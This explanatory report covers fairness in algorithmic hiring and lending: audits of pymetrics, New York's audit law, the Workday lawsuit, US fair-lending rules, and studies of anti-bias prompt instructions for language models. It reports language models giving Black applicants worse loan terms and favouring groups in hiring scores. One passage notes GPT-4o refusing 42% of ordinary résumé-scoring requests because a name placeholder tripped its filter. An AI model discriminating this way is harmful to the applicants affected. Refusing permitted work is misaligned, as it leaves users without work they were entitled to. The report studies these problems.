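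Luck in testing is a less convincing explanation. With 2,000 players from each racial group, a measured ratio of 0.80 is usually within about 0.05 of the true ratio. Choosing among many sets of features makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, but this seems unlikely to hide gaps averaging 29 points.

The yearly re-tests should have caught failing models whatever the cause. Perhaps pymetrics did catch some, but only after thousands of people had applied. It may also have lacked data on race, because employers decide whether it can ask their applicants about it.

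### Rejection by every employer

When many employers buy from one vendor, all of them can also reject the same person. The vendor pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for any other position the person applies to. Forty-two of its models served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers that shared a model could get the same score twice.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate in the data, this would have been about 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation.

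Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 applicants. Each got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people who apply only to positions related to the ones they actually chose would need 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

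Repeated rejection can be fair, because independent recruiters would also tend to agree about a weak candidate. The researchers compare their results with the experiment that sent fictitious résumés to 108 large US employers, where rejections coincided about as often as chance would predict. The comparison is inconclusive, because the designers of that experiment made the résumés about equally good, leaving employers little to agree on. Still, a biased recruiter can turn people away from only one firm, while a vendor's flawed model or game can affect applicants at many. The four-fifths rule doesn't address this, because it compares groups, not individuals' repeated rejections.

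### Limits of the study and the company's response

About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the table, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applications and positions. The percentages could be too high or too low, because people who report their race may differ from those who don't.

The researchers had no data on job performance, so they cannot say whether the rejected applicants would have done the work well, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well, which matters for whether the gaps were illegal. They also don't know whom the employers hired. The four-fifths rule has no legal force for some of the positions, which were outside the United States.

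Most importantly for the comparison with people, no human recruiters screened the same applicants for the same jobs. Bommasani and colleagues note that the experiment with 108 employers found discrimination against Black names in about 7% of positions. That figure isn't directly comparable to the software's 10.62%, because the experiment measured how employers treated equally good résumés, whereas the pymetrics figure may include real differences between applicants. The study shows that the rule did not reliably hold in use, but human screening could have produced larger or smaller gaps.

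Harver, the software company that now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Under the data agreement, the company could ask the researchers to describe any steps it took to fix the problems they found, but their paper describes none. pymetrics deserves credit for handing over the data and giving up any veto over the results. The researchers acknowledge that other vendors may now be less willing to do the same.

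### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by gender, race and combinations of the two.

A firm called BABL AI audited pymetrics. According to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), pymetrics ran the tests and BABL AI reviewed them. The tests pooled applications from 2022 across many jobs and employers, and gave an impact ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants. BABL AI marked the result "PASS" but noted that it did not certify the software as free of bias. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in 82 positions, using data that included 2022.

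BABL AI accepted pooled data, as the city's guidance permits. Under that guidance, a vendor can combine data from several employers, and the worked example appears to merge all of it into one calculation. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators and auditors to measure each position separately.

*Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' guide for applicants, reports results from a newer audit that look better. In 2024, Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main racial groups, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white applicants. The company tells applicants that its assessments are fair. The models may well have improved since 2022, but we can't tell from pooled figures whether the gaps in individual positions have closed.

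The law also leaves employers to decide whether it covers them, which researchers have found limits its effect. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

An employer can ask for more than the law requires. In Human Resources Director's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Bana advises employers to use the contract to require vendors to report selection rates by position and group. She also suggests letting a small random sample of rejected applicants through and tracking how they perform.

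### A vendor compares its own model with language models

Eightfold, another company that sells hiring software, reports much better results for its own model. The comparison comes from *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), whose four authors all work for Eightfold and so had a commercial interest in the outcome. They took about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs and removed names and other identifying details from the résumés. They then had Eightfold's Match Score, a scoring model trained on hiring data, and nine language models rate how well each candidate fitted the job. The language models' prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to judge candidates by race, gender or other protected attributes.

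The researchers counted a rating at or above a model's median as a selection. Match Score's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957, while the language models' lowest ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. Match Score was also more accurate. Given a successful and an unsuccessful candidate, it would rate the successful one higher about 85% of the time, compared with 74% to 77% for the language models.

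There are reasons for caution besides the conflict of interest. Candidates counted as "successful" if they reached at least an on-site interview or similar stage. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they chose whom to interview, some of its accuracy reflects recruiters following those ratings. The impact ratios pool many jobs, as the pymetrics audits did. The lowest ratio can also depend on one small group. For GPT-4o, only Native American candidates fell below 0.8, while Black candidates were at 0.86 and Asian candidates had the highest selection rate. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old.

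The comparison suggests that redaction and an anti-bias instruction together don't guarantee equal selection rates. But Anzenberg and colleagues did not report results without the instruction, so nobody can tell from their data whether it helped.

### The lawsuit against Workday

US courts have not decided how far a software vendor is responsible for gaps like these. The main case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, filed in 2023. He says that companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law, because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do.

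In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed people with similar age-discrimination claims to join the lawsuit, and more than 15,000 have. She also let claims under California law go ahead, as Morgan (2026) reports in *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*. Private lawsuits like this matter more now that the federal government is retreating from disparate-impact enforcement. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding anyone accountable for automated hiring.

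On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse wider group claims over race, sex, age and disability, which it said could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also argues that the three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work differently for each customer.

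That argument has some merit if gaps vary between positions, as they did at pymetrics. Evidence from individual positions can expose discrimination that a pooled audit misses, but it may also make it harder for applicants to sue as a group. The hearing on the age claims is scheduled for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

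## Fairness rules in lending

Lenders have a better record of who was qualified than most employers do, because a borrower either repays a loan or defaults on it. As in hiring, though, the record leaves out everyone the lender turned away.

In 2023, US lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans, compared with 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to government figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Most of that gap comes from differences in applicants' finances. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that 1 to 2 percentage points remain after accounting for observed risk factors, and that unobserved factors explain at least some of the remainder. Software may therefore have less human bias to remove from mortgage approvals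 than the raw figures suggest.

### From default risk to a decision and a price

A lender's scoring model estimates the probability p that an applicant will default. Suppose the lender offers $100 for a year in return for r dollars of interest. The money costs the lender $4, and a default costs it $60 of the loan plus all the interest. Then

expected profit = (1 − p) × r − 60p − 4

If everyone pays $12 in interest, the profit falls to zero at a risk of p = 8/72, or about 11%, so the lender rejects anyone with a higher risk. A lender can also charge each borrower a price that just covers their risk, r = (4 + 60p) / (1 − p), which is $5.31 for someone with a 2% risk and $9.57 for someone with an 8% risk. A group can therefore do badly because of the predictions, the cut-off or the price.

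The oldest fairness rule in lending is a ban on using protected attributes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against credit discrimination, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes those rules, amended them in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) but kept the ban. Age is the only protected attribute that a statistically sound scoring system may use, and the system may not count old age against anyone.

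### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A model that obeys the ban can still produce a large gap, so the second rule is to look for another model that predicts default about as well and has a smaller gap. The idea comes from disparate-impact law, which lets a plaintiff defeat a firm's justification by pointing to an alternative that would serve the firm's goals equally well with less harm. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that such alternatives may be available because many different models can be about equally accurate, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean lower accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact. It proposes a duty for firms to search, since plaintiffs are poorly placed to find an alternative and firms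 have had little reason to look.

A search has four steps:

1. Measure the current model's gap on past applicants. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask about race, so testers usually estimate it from surnames and addresses.
2. Train many alternatives, for example by dropping a variable, changing the settings, or adding a fairness penalty as in constrained training.
3. Discard those that predict default noticeably worse.
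4. Choose the remaining model with the smallest gap, and check it on applicants who played no part in the choice.

Suppose a lender tests five models on 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants and knows whether each one would have repaid. Each model approves the 5,640 applicants it rates safest.

| Model | Defaults among those approved | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
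|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 4.0% | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| One variable dropped | 4.0% | 59% | 46% | 0.78 |
| Different settings | 3.9% | 61% | 38% | 0.62 |
| Light fairness penalty | 4.1% | 58% | 50% | 0.86 |
| Heavy fairness penalty | 5.2% | 57% | 54% | 0.95 |

A lender that looked only at defaults would choose the third model, which has the widest gap. The light penalty raises the impact ratio above the four-fifths threshold but leads to about six more defaults. Under it, 160 more Black applicants and 160 fewer white applicants get loans, although the lender could approve more people in total if it accepted more risk.

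The model with the light penalty counts as performing "equally well" only if one allows for some sampling error. A default rate of 4.0% measured on 5,640 loans has a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 5,640), or 0.26 percentage points. The light penalty's extra 0.1 points could therefore easily be chance, but the heavy penalty's extra 1.2 points are too large to dismiss that easily. A lender that accepts no measured increase in defaults would have to settle for dropping one variable, and its impact ratio would stay below 0.8.

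### The Upstart monitorship

The best-known public example of such a search ended in a dispute over accuracy. Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning, agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

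Relman Colfax (2024) found no quantitative evidence that any variable in the model was a close proxy for a protected attribute. But it found lower approval rates for Black applicants, and an alternative model that would probably have been viable and narrowed the gap. A lender can therefore find no close proxies among its variables and still have a gap that another model would reduce. The parties' joint statement (Protect Borrowers, 2024) adds that the monitor found no disparities in pricing.

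Upstart never adopted the alternative proposed by the monitor, Relman Colfax. Upstart had updated its model by the time the monitor finished analysing it for the third report, so the monitor recommended applying the method to the new model and to later updates. It also recommended comparing models in a way that allows for uncertainty about how any model will perform. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but it objected that the alternative would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate. It offered its own alternative, which the monitor did not validate. The voluntary agreement gave the monitor access to the model but no power to resolve the dispute, and the parties reached an impasse, as the version of the statement on Upstart's site acknowledges.

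### Disparate impact under US credit law in late 2026

Lenders had a stronger reason to search for alternatives while regulators accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA. Regulation B had recognised such claims since 1977, under the name "effects test". In a final rule published on 22 April 2026, the CFPB removed that language and stated that ECOA does not provide for an effects test. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

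The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other attributes. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that also refer to the effects of an action, and the CFPB finds no such language in ECOA. Opponents, who sent most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal, cite a 1976 Senate report on the law, which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

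Disparate treatment remains illegal, as does using a neutral criterion as a proxy with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". Because the ban includes "advantaging", a lender that picks the model with the light penalty could face the same objection that the Office of Legal Counsel raises against race-neutral corrections in hiring.

Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. But the CFPB's rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015, so private plaintiffs can still bring them against mortgage lenders. For a credit card or personal loan, a plaintiff would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA, or rely on state law.

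Courts may still reject the rule. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them alongside the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second lawsuit against the rule.

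### Do algorithms treat borrowers more equally than loan officers?

In a 2022 study of US mortgage prices, the economists Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace compared online lenders that relied heavily on algorithms with other lenders. They used loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that bear the cost of defaults and charge lenders a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. A lender therefore has no credit-risk reason to charge different rates to two borrowers with the same fee, but Black and Latino borrowers paid more. The gaps at the online lenders were about as large for these loans, though smaller for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. An algorithm can produce such gaps without any error in predicting default, for example if it charges more to people who are less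 likely to shop around.

Later evidence is also mixed. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds gaps in access to loans between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, even among customers of the same loan officer. Automated underwriting is associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. *Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending*, which covers banks, credit unions and online lenders from 2018 to 2023, finds that Black and Hispanic borrowers consistently got worse terms than white borrowers, after controlling for loan and borrower characteristics.

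The clearest case for automation comes from small-business lending during the pandemic. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government guaranteed the loans, so private lenders took no credit risk and mainly had to decide which firms to serve. Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned firms got these loans disproportionately from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Automation helped partly by making small loans worth processing and reaching more places, and partly by removing human discretion. But these lenders didn't have to predict who would default, so the result is little evidence about scoring models.

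### Why better predictions can widen a gap

Fuster and colleagues (2022) compared a traditional statistical model of mortgage default with a more flexible machine-learning model. The new model was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from it. In a simulated market, it increased the differences in interest rates between groups, mainly by fitting more complicated patterns rather than by inferring borrowers' race or ethnicity.

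For example, suppose an old model puts 100 people from group A and 100 from group B in one risk band. In A, 75 people have a 5% risk of default and 25 have a 15% risk. In B, 50 have a 5% risk and 50 have a 15% risk. The old model assigns everyone the average risk of 8.75%, so everyone pays $10.14 under the earlier formula. A better model separates the two kinds of borrower, so the lower-risk borrowers pay $7.37 and the higher-risk borrowers pay $15.29. The average price falls to $9.35 in A and rises to $11.33 in B.

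The new prices reflect each borrower's risk more accurately, and half of group B pays less than before. Whether the gap of nearly $2 is unfair depends partly on why more of B's members are high-risk, which the repayment record doesn't show. A ban on using race has no effect here because the new model doesn't use race.

### Thin credit files

Two groups with identical risks can still have unequal access to credit if lenders know less about one of them. Lenders know less about people with thin files, who have had few loans or cards, or have borrowed from sources that don't report to credit bureaus.

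Suppose that in each group, half the applicants have a 2% risk of default and half have a 14% risk. With a full file, the model can tell which is which. With a thin one, it can only give the average, 8%. In group A, 80% of applicants have full files, compared with 40% in group B, and thin files are equally common among safe and risky applicants. The lender approves everyone with an estimated risk below 6%:

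| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe applicants with full files, approved | 40% | 20% |
| Safe applicants with thin files, rejected | 10% | 30% |
| Risky applicants, rejected | 50% | 50% |

The scores are calibrated, the cut-off is the same for everyone and the groups are equally creditworthy. Yet the impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, and a safe applicant from B is half as likely to be approved as a safe applicant from A. The problem can also reinforce itself, because people who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one.

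A thin file can help an applicant. If the cut-off were 10%, the lender would approve everyone with a thin file, and B's approval rate would be 80% compared with A's 60%. Thin files hurt applicants when the average risk is above the lender's cut-off, as it often is with cautious lenders.

Searching among models doesn't solve this if they all rely on the same files. The lender could approve thin-file applicants at the price for an 8% risk, but a safe borrower would then pay $9.57 instead of the $5.31 they would pay with a full file. More information, such as a record of rent payments, would help more. The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B still suggests that lenders could design special programmes for people who lack credit experience, but the 2026 amendment bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility.

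### Telling a language model to use no bias

Language models may react to an applicant's race even without training on a lender's past loans. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

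The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, about the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were larger for applicants with weaker credit. All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher rates for Black applicants, though not all had a gap in approvals.

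The researchers then repeated the test on GPT-4 Turbo, adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared at every credit score, and the interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

This is a large effect for a single sentence, but the test was artificial because a lender would not normally put an applicant's race in the prompt. When Bowen and colleagues used names to suggest race instead, the gaps were much smaller, at 1.3 percentage points for approval and 0.10 points for interest rates. When they used cities, the interest-rate gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not statistically significant. They tested the instruction only on applications that stated the applicant's race,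 so their results don't show whether it would have removed these smaller gaps.

They also compared the model with real lenders, using 1,000 mortgages that lenders had approved. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. In a 2026 presentation of the study, Bowen, Price and colleagues give the difference in interest rates between Black and white borrowers after adjusting for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the property:

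| Who set the rate | Extra interest for Black borrowers, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Real lenders | 0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race hidden | 0.06 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race stated | 0.43 |

The real lenders had no detectable bias in pricing for the model to correct, and a model that knew the borrower's race would have introduced bias. Hiding race also seems to have worked better than stating it and asking the model to ignore it, although the two tests used different loans. The comparison excludes applicants the lenders rejected.

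### Newer models and other instructions

The gap may no longer exist in current models, at least when names are the only clue to race. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 12 consumer credit files under 40 sets of names. They found no significant racial gap in loan approvals, ratings or rankings, though their ranking test for lending could have missed a small penalty. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested smaller models whose weights anyone can download and also found no gap in mortgage approvals when they changed only the name. Neither study tested an anti-bias instruction or stated the applicant's race outright, so they don't replicate the main experiment by Bowen and colleagues.

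Agarwal and colleagues did test instructions, with much less encouraging results. They started with real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each, replacing the neighbourhood's income level and minority share with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. They gave the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small downloadable models, both without an instruction and with each of three different instructions.

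Without an instruction, Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-neighbourhood version of an application 12.0 percentage points more often on average. Telling it to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up cut the gap to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was 4.1 points without an instruction and 6.8 points when it was told to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). None of the instructions reduced the gap in all four models.

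The test conditions were unfavourable to the models in two ways. The prompts contained no credit score, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also did not use the message format on which most of the models had been trained, which could have weakened the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood's minority share. But the prompts stated this share as a number, so the models should have had little difficulty identifying what to ignore.

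The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for denials. The researchers made 60 comparisons, one for each combination of model, state and minority group, using only applications that the model denied in both versions. The models gave the reason "Other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 comparisons without an instruction and in 35 with the instruction to obey ECOA. Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial so that applicants can correct a mistake or improve their finances before they apply again, but "Other" doesn't tell them what to correct or improve.

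## Telling a language model to ignore race and gender

Anyone who can write a prompt can add an anti-bias instruction, and an employer that pays for access to a language model it can't retrain has few other options. In the mortgage experiments, one such instruction removed GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in approvals, but others widened the gap in some smaller models. The evidence from hiring is mostly discouraging.

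Researchers have worded these instructions in different ways:

- "In this evaluation, please completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" opens an instruction that Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave in Japanese. It goes on to forbid the model to infer gender from the name.
- "You must uphold our company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" opens one by Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. The rest asks for a fair and unbiased evaluation.
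- Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender.

A company that builds a screening tool usually writes a system message, which applies to every application, and then sends each résumé in a separate message. Gerszberg and colleagues put their instruction in the system message, so the model reads it before the résumé. Hoffstedde and colleagues put theirs after the résumé, just before the scoring guidelines.

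### How the sentence changes an answer

Developers train models to follow instructions, which is the main reason to expect that telling one to ignore race and gender will work. A request to answer in French makes French words more likely, and a request to ignore gender should make the answer depend less on gender. But the name is still in the prompt, and the instruction is just more text that changes the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

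It helps to measure those probabilities in log-odds. If p is the probability of a yes, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0 means an even chance and a higher number means a likelier yes. Suppose a model reads the same résumé with a man's name and with a woman's:

| Prompt | Log-odds, man | Log-odds, woman | Chance of a yes, man | Chance of a yes, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.60 | 1.00 | 64.6% | 73.1% |
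| Instruction that weakens the effect of gender | 0.75 | 0.85 | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Instruction that makes every yes likelier | 3.60 | 4.00 | 97.3% | 98.2% |

The last row has the smallest gap in acceptance, less than one percentage point. The gap shrinks only because the model now accepts nearly everyone; gender affects the log-odds as much as it did without an instruction. If the employer ranked applicants by these probabilities and interviewed the top few, the woman would still have the advantage.

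To follow the instruction fully, the model would have to give the answer it would have given without reading the name. People are bad at this too. Christian and Mazor compare the problem to hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out can't work out what they would have predicted beforehand, even when researchers tell them to correct for it or reward them for doing so.

### An early success

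The first results were encouraging. Tamkin and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, wrote 70 scenarios involving a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's demographic details to produce 9,450 questions, which they put to the company's model Claude 2.0. Without an anti-bias instruction, the model favoured women and non-white people in some of the scenarios.

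Tamkin and colleagues then tried several instructions, and the best two cut the measured gap to about 0.15 in log-odds. For someone with an even chance, that is the difference between 50% and about 54%. The model's decisions still had a correlation of about 92% with its original ones, so the instructions hadn't made it answer at random. The researchers presented this as a step towards safer use, but they did not endorse letting a model make such high-risk decisions automatically.

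This was one model, and the high correlation shows only that its decisions stayed similar, which is no evidence that they were good ones.

### The Japanese résumé test

Hoffstedde and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models. They took 60 real American résumés, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format, and put 12 male and 12 female names on each. Five models scored every version from 1 to 10 for two jobs, either finance manager and secretary or doctor and nurse. The test was repeated under three conditions (no safeguard, an instruction, and automatic removal of the name), for a total of 43,200 requests.

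Without a safeguard, women scored 0.16 points higher overall than men with the same résumé, which is about the same as giving one woman in six an extra point. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, even though few managers in Japan are women.

With the instruction, the gap was 0.14 points. The small drop could easily be chance, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about two fifths. The instruction may have narrowed the gap a little, but it clearly didn't eliminate it. Relative to how much the scores varied, the estimated gap fell by about a quarter for GPT-4o and rose for Llama 3.3, the only model that had no significant gap to begin with.

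Removing the name eliminated nearly the whole gap. This was inevitable because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Real résumés can contain other clues to gender. The software replaced each name with a placeholder for a private person, and GPT-4o then unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. A more natural replacement, such as "the applicant", might avoid this.

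Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, and they acknowledge that another might work better.

### More equal, but further from a blind decision

Christian and Mazor compared three wordings, using 65 scenarios adapted from the Anthropic set. They wrote each scenario for a man and a woman of each of four races, and in a blind version that left out race and used "they". They measured the log-odds that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, would answer yes.

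The instructions partly reduced the average gaps between groups. Both models still favoured Black people under all three, and Qwen still favoured women. But the instructions also moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave to the blind version. The table shows the average distance in log-odds, ignoring direction:

| What the prompt asked for | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
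| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

In the last condition, the models saw the blind version of the scenario, but the original was still there earlier in the conversation. The average gaps between groups were no longer significant, but the answers were still far from those the models gave when they saw only the blind version.

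A model can treat groups more equally while moving away from the blind answer. Suppose the blind answer has log-odds of 0, and without an instruction the model gives a man −1 and a woman +1. If an instruction moves both to +3, the gap between them disappears, but each is now 3 away from the blind answer instead of 1. The model now says yes to both, although the blind decision was a toss-up. Qwen did say yes more readily under all three instructions.

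The distances may matter less in practice than they seem to. A move from 6 to 10 in log-odds is large on this scale, but the model almost certainly answers yes either way. Changing "he" or "she" to "they" may also affect the answers a little, so some of the distance may not come from race and gender. Still, an employer who adds one of these sentences shouldn't assume that the model will make the same decision it would have made without knowing race and gender.

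Christian and Mazor got better results by letting the model send the case to a fresh copy of itself whose prompt left out the person's race or gender. When the researchers removed those details themselves and supplied the copy's answer, both models mostly adopted it. The gaps between groups were no longer significant, and the answers were closer to those given without race or gender than with any instruction alone.

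The models did this less well unaided. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. GPT-4.1 left a gendered pronoun in 33% of its requests to the copy, and Qwen in 78%. When told "do not discriminate", the models almost never consulted a copy. An employer who wants a blind decision would do better to redact the file before sending it to the model.

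### Asking for reasons, values or a fairer recruiter

Gerszberg and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt, the diversity sentence quoted above and a request to explain the answer. They gave seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, 120 real résumés with names or pronouns that signalled gender. The models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumés, but most offered women less pay, with an overall gap of under 3 cents on the dollar.

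The two additions did not consistently reduce bias, alone or together. Asking for reasons cut the hiring rate by 15% to 26%, or by 34% to 40% when the prompt also included the diversity sentence.

The 2024 thesis's measure of bias may understate what the additions did, because it depends on statistical significance rather than the size of the gap. The score is 1 minus the p-value (the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real one). With 3,000 answers per gender, a gap of 10 percentage points around a 50% hiring rate has a p-value close to zero, and a gap of 5 points has a p-value of about 0.0001. An instruction that halved the gap from 10 points to 5 would barely change the score. The models tested are also now old.

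A prompt can also assign the model a role. Keita and colleagues found that five models estimated higher salaries for male versions of the same résumés. They gave the models two roles, a recruiter working under time pressure with no anti-bias training and a senior expert with fairness training who uses standardised methods. They asked for a salary in three ways, making 15 comparisons across the five models.

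The fairness-trained role significantly narrowed the gap in seven comparisons, widened it in two, and had no clear effect in six. The significant changes ranged from $250 to $1,004. When the researchers told the models to consider the entire profile, which is closest to normal use, only GPT-3.5's gap changed significantly, narrowing by $321. Every model still gave men more. The role affected average salaries more than the gap, raising Llama's by 7.2% and lowering Mistral's by 9.4%. The two roles also differ in experience and method, so the results don't isolate the effect of mentioning fairness.

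Telling the models to base the salary on the name alone, while still showing them the whole résumé, widened the gender gap in eight of ten cases. So a sentence in the prompt can change how much a name affects the salary, but increasing that effect seems easier than removing it.

Telling a model to follow anti-discrimination law didn't help much either. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of video interviews. They changed the names, pronouns and other signs of identity, and asked eight models to rate each application from 1 to 5. Women generally got moderately higher ratings than men, and minority applicants got moderately higher ratings than white applicants. The general pattern remained when the researchers told GPT-3.5 to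 follow the anti-discrimination protections in the EEOC's guidelines.

### The bias an instruction has to correct

An instruction acts on whatever bias the model already has, and that bias has changed from one generation of models to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, measured it in fourteen models without an anti-bias instruction. They adapted the experiment that sent fictitious résumés to 108 large US employers. Each model read 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except for a Black or white name, and answered yes or no to a phone interview for real entry-level vacancies. They made a similar comparison between men and women for thirteen of the models.

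The table shows half of the models. A positive number means that white or male applicants got more callbacks, in percentage points.

| Model | Released | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
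| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5's racial gap is almost the same, in percentage points, as the one among the 108 employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants and four had no significant gap. The gender gaps reversed in the same way.

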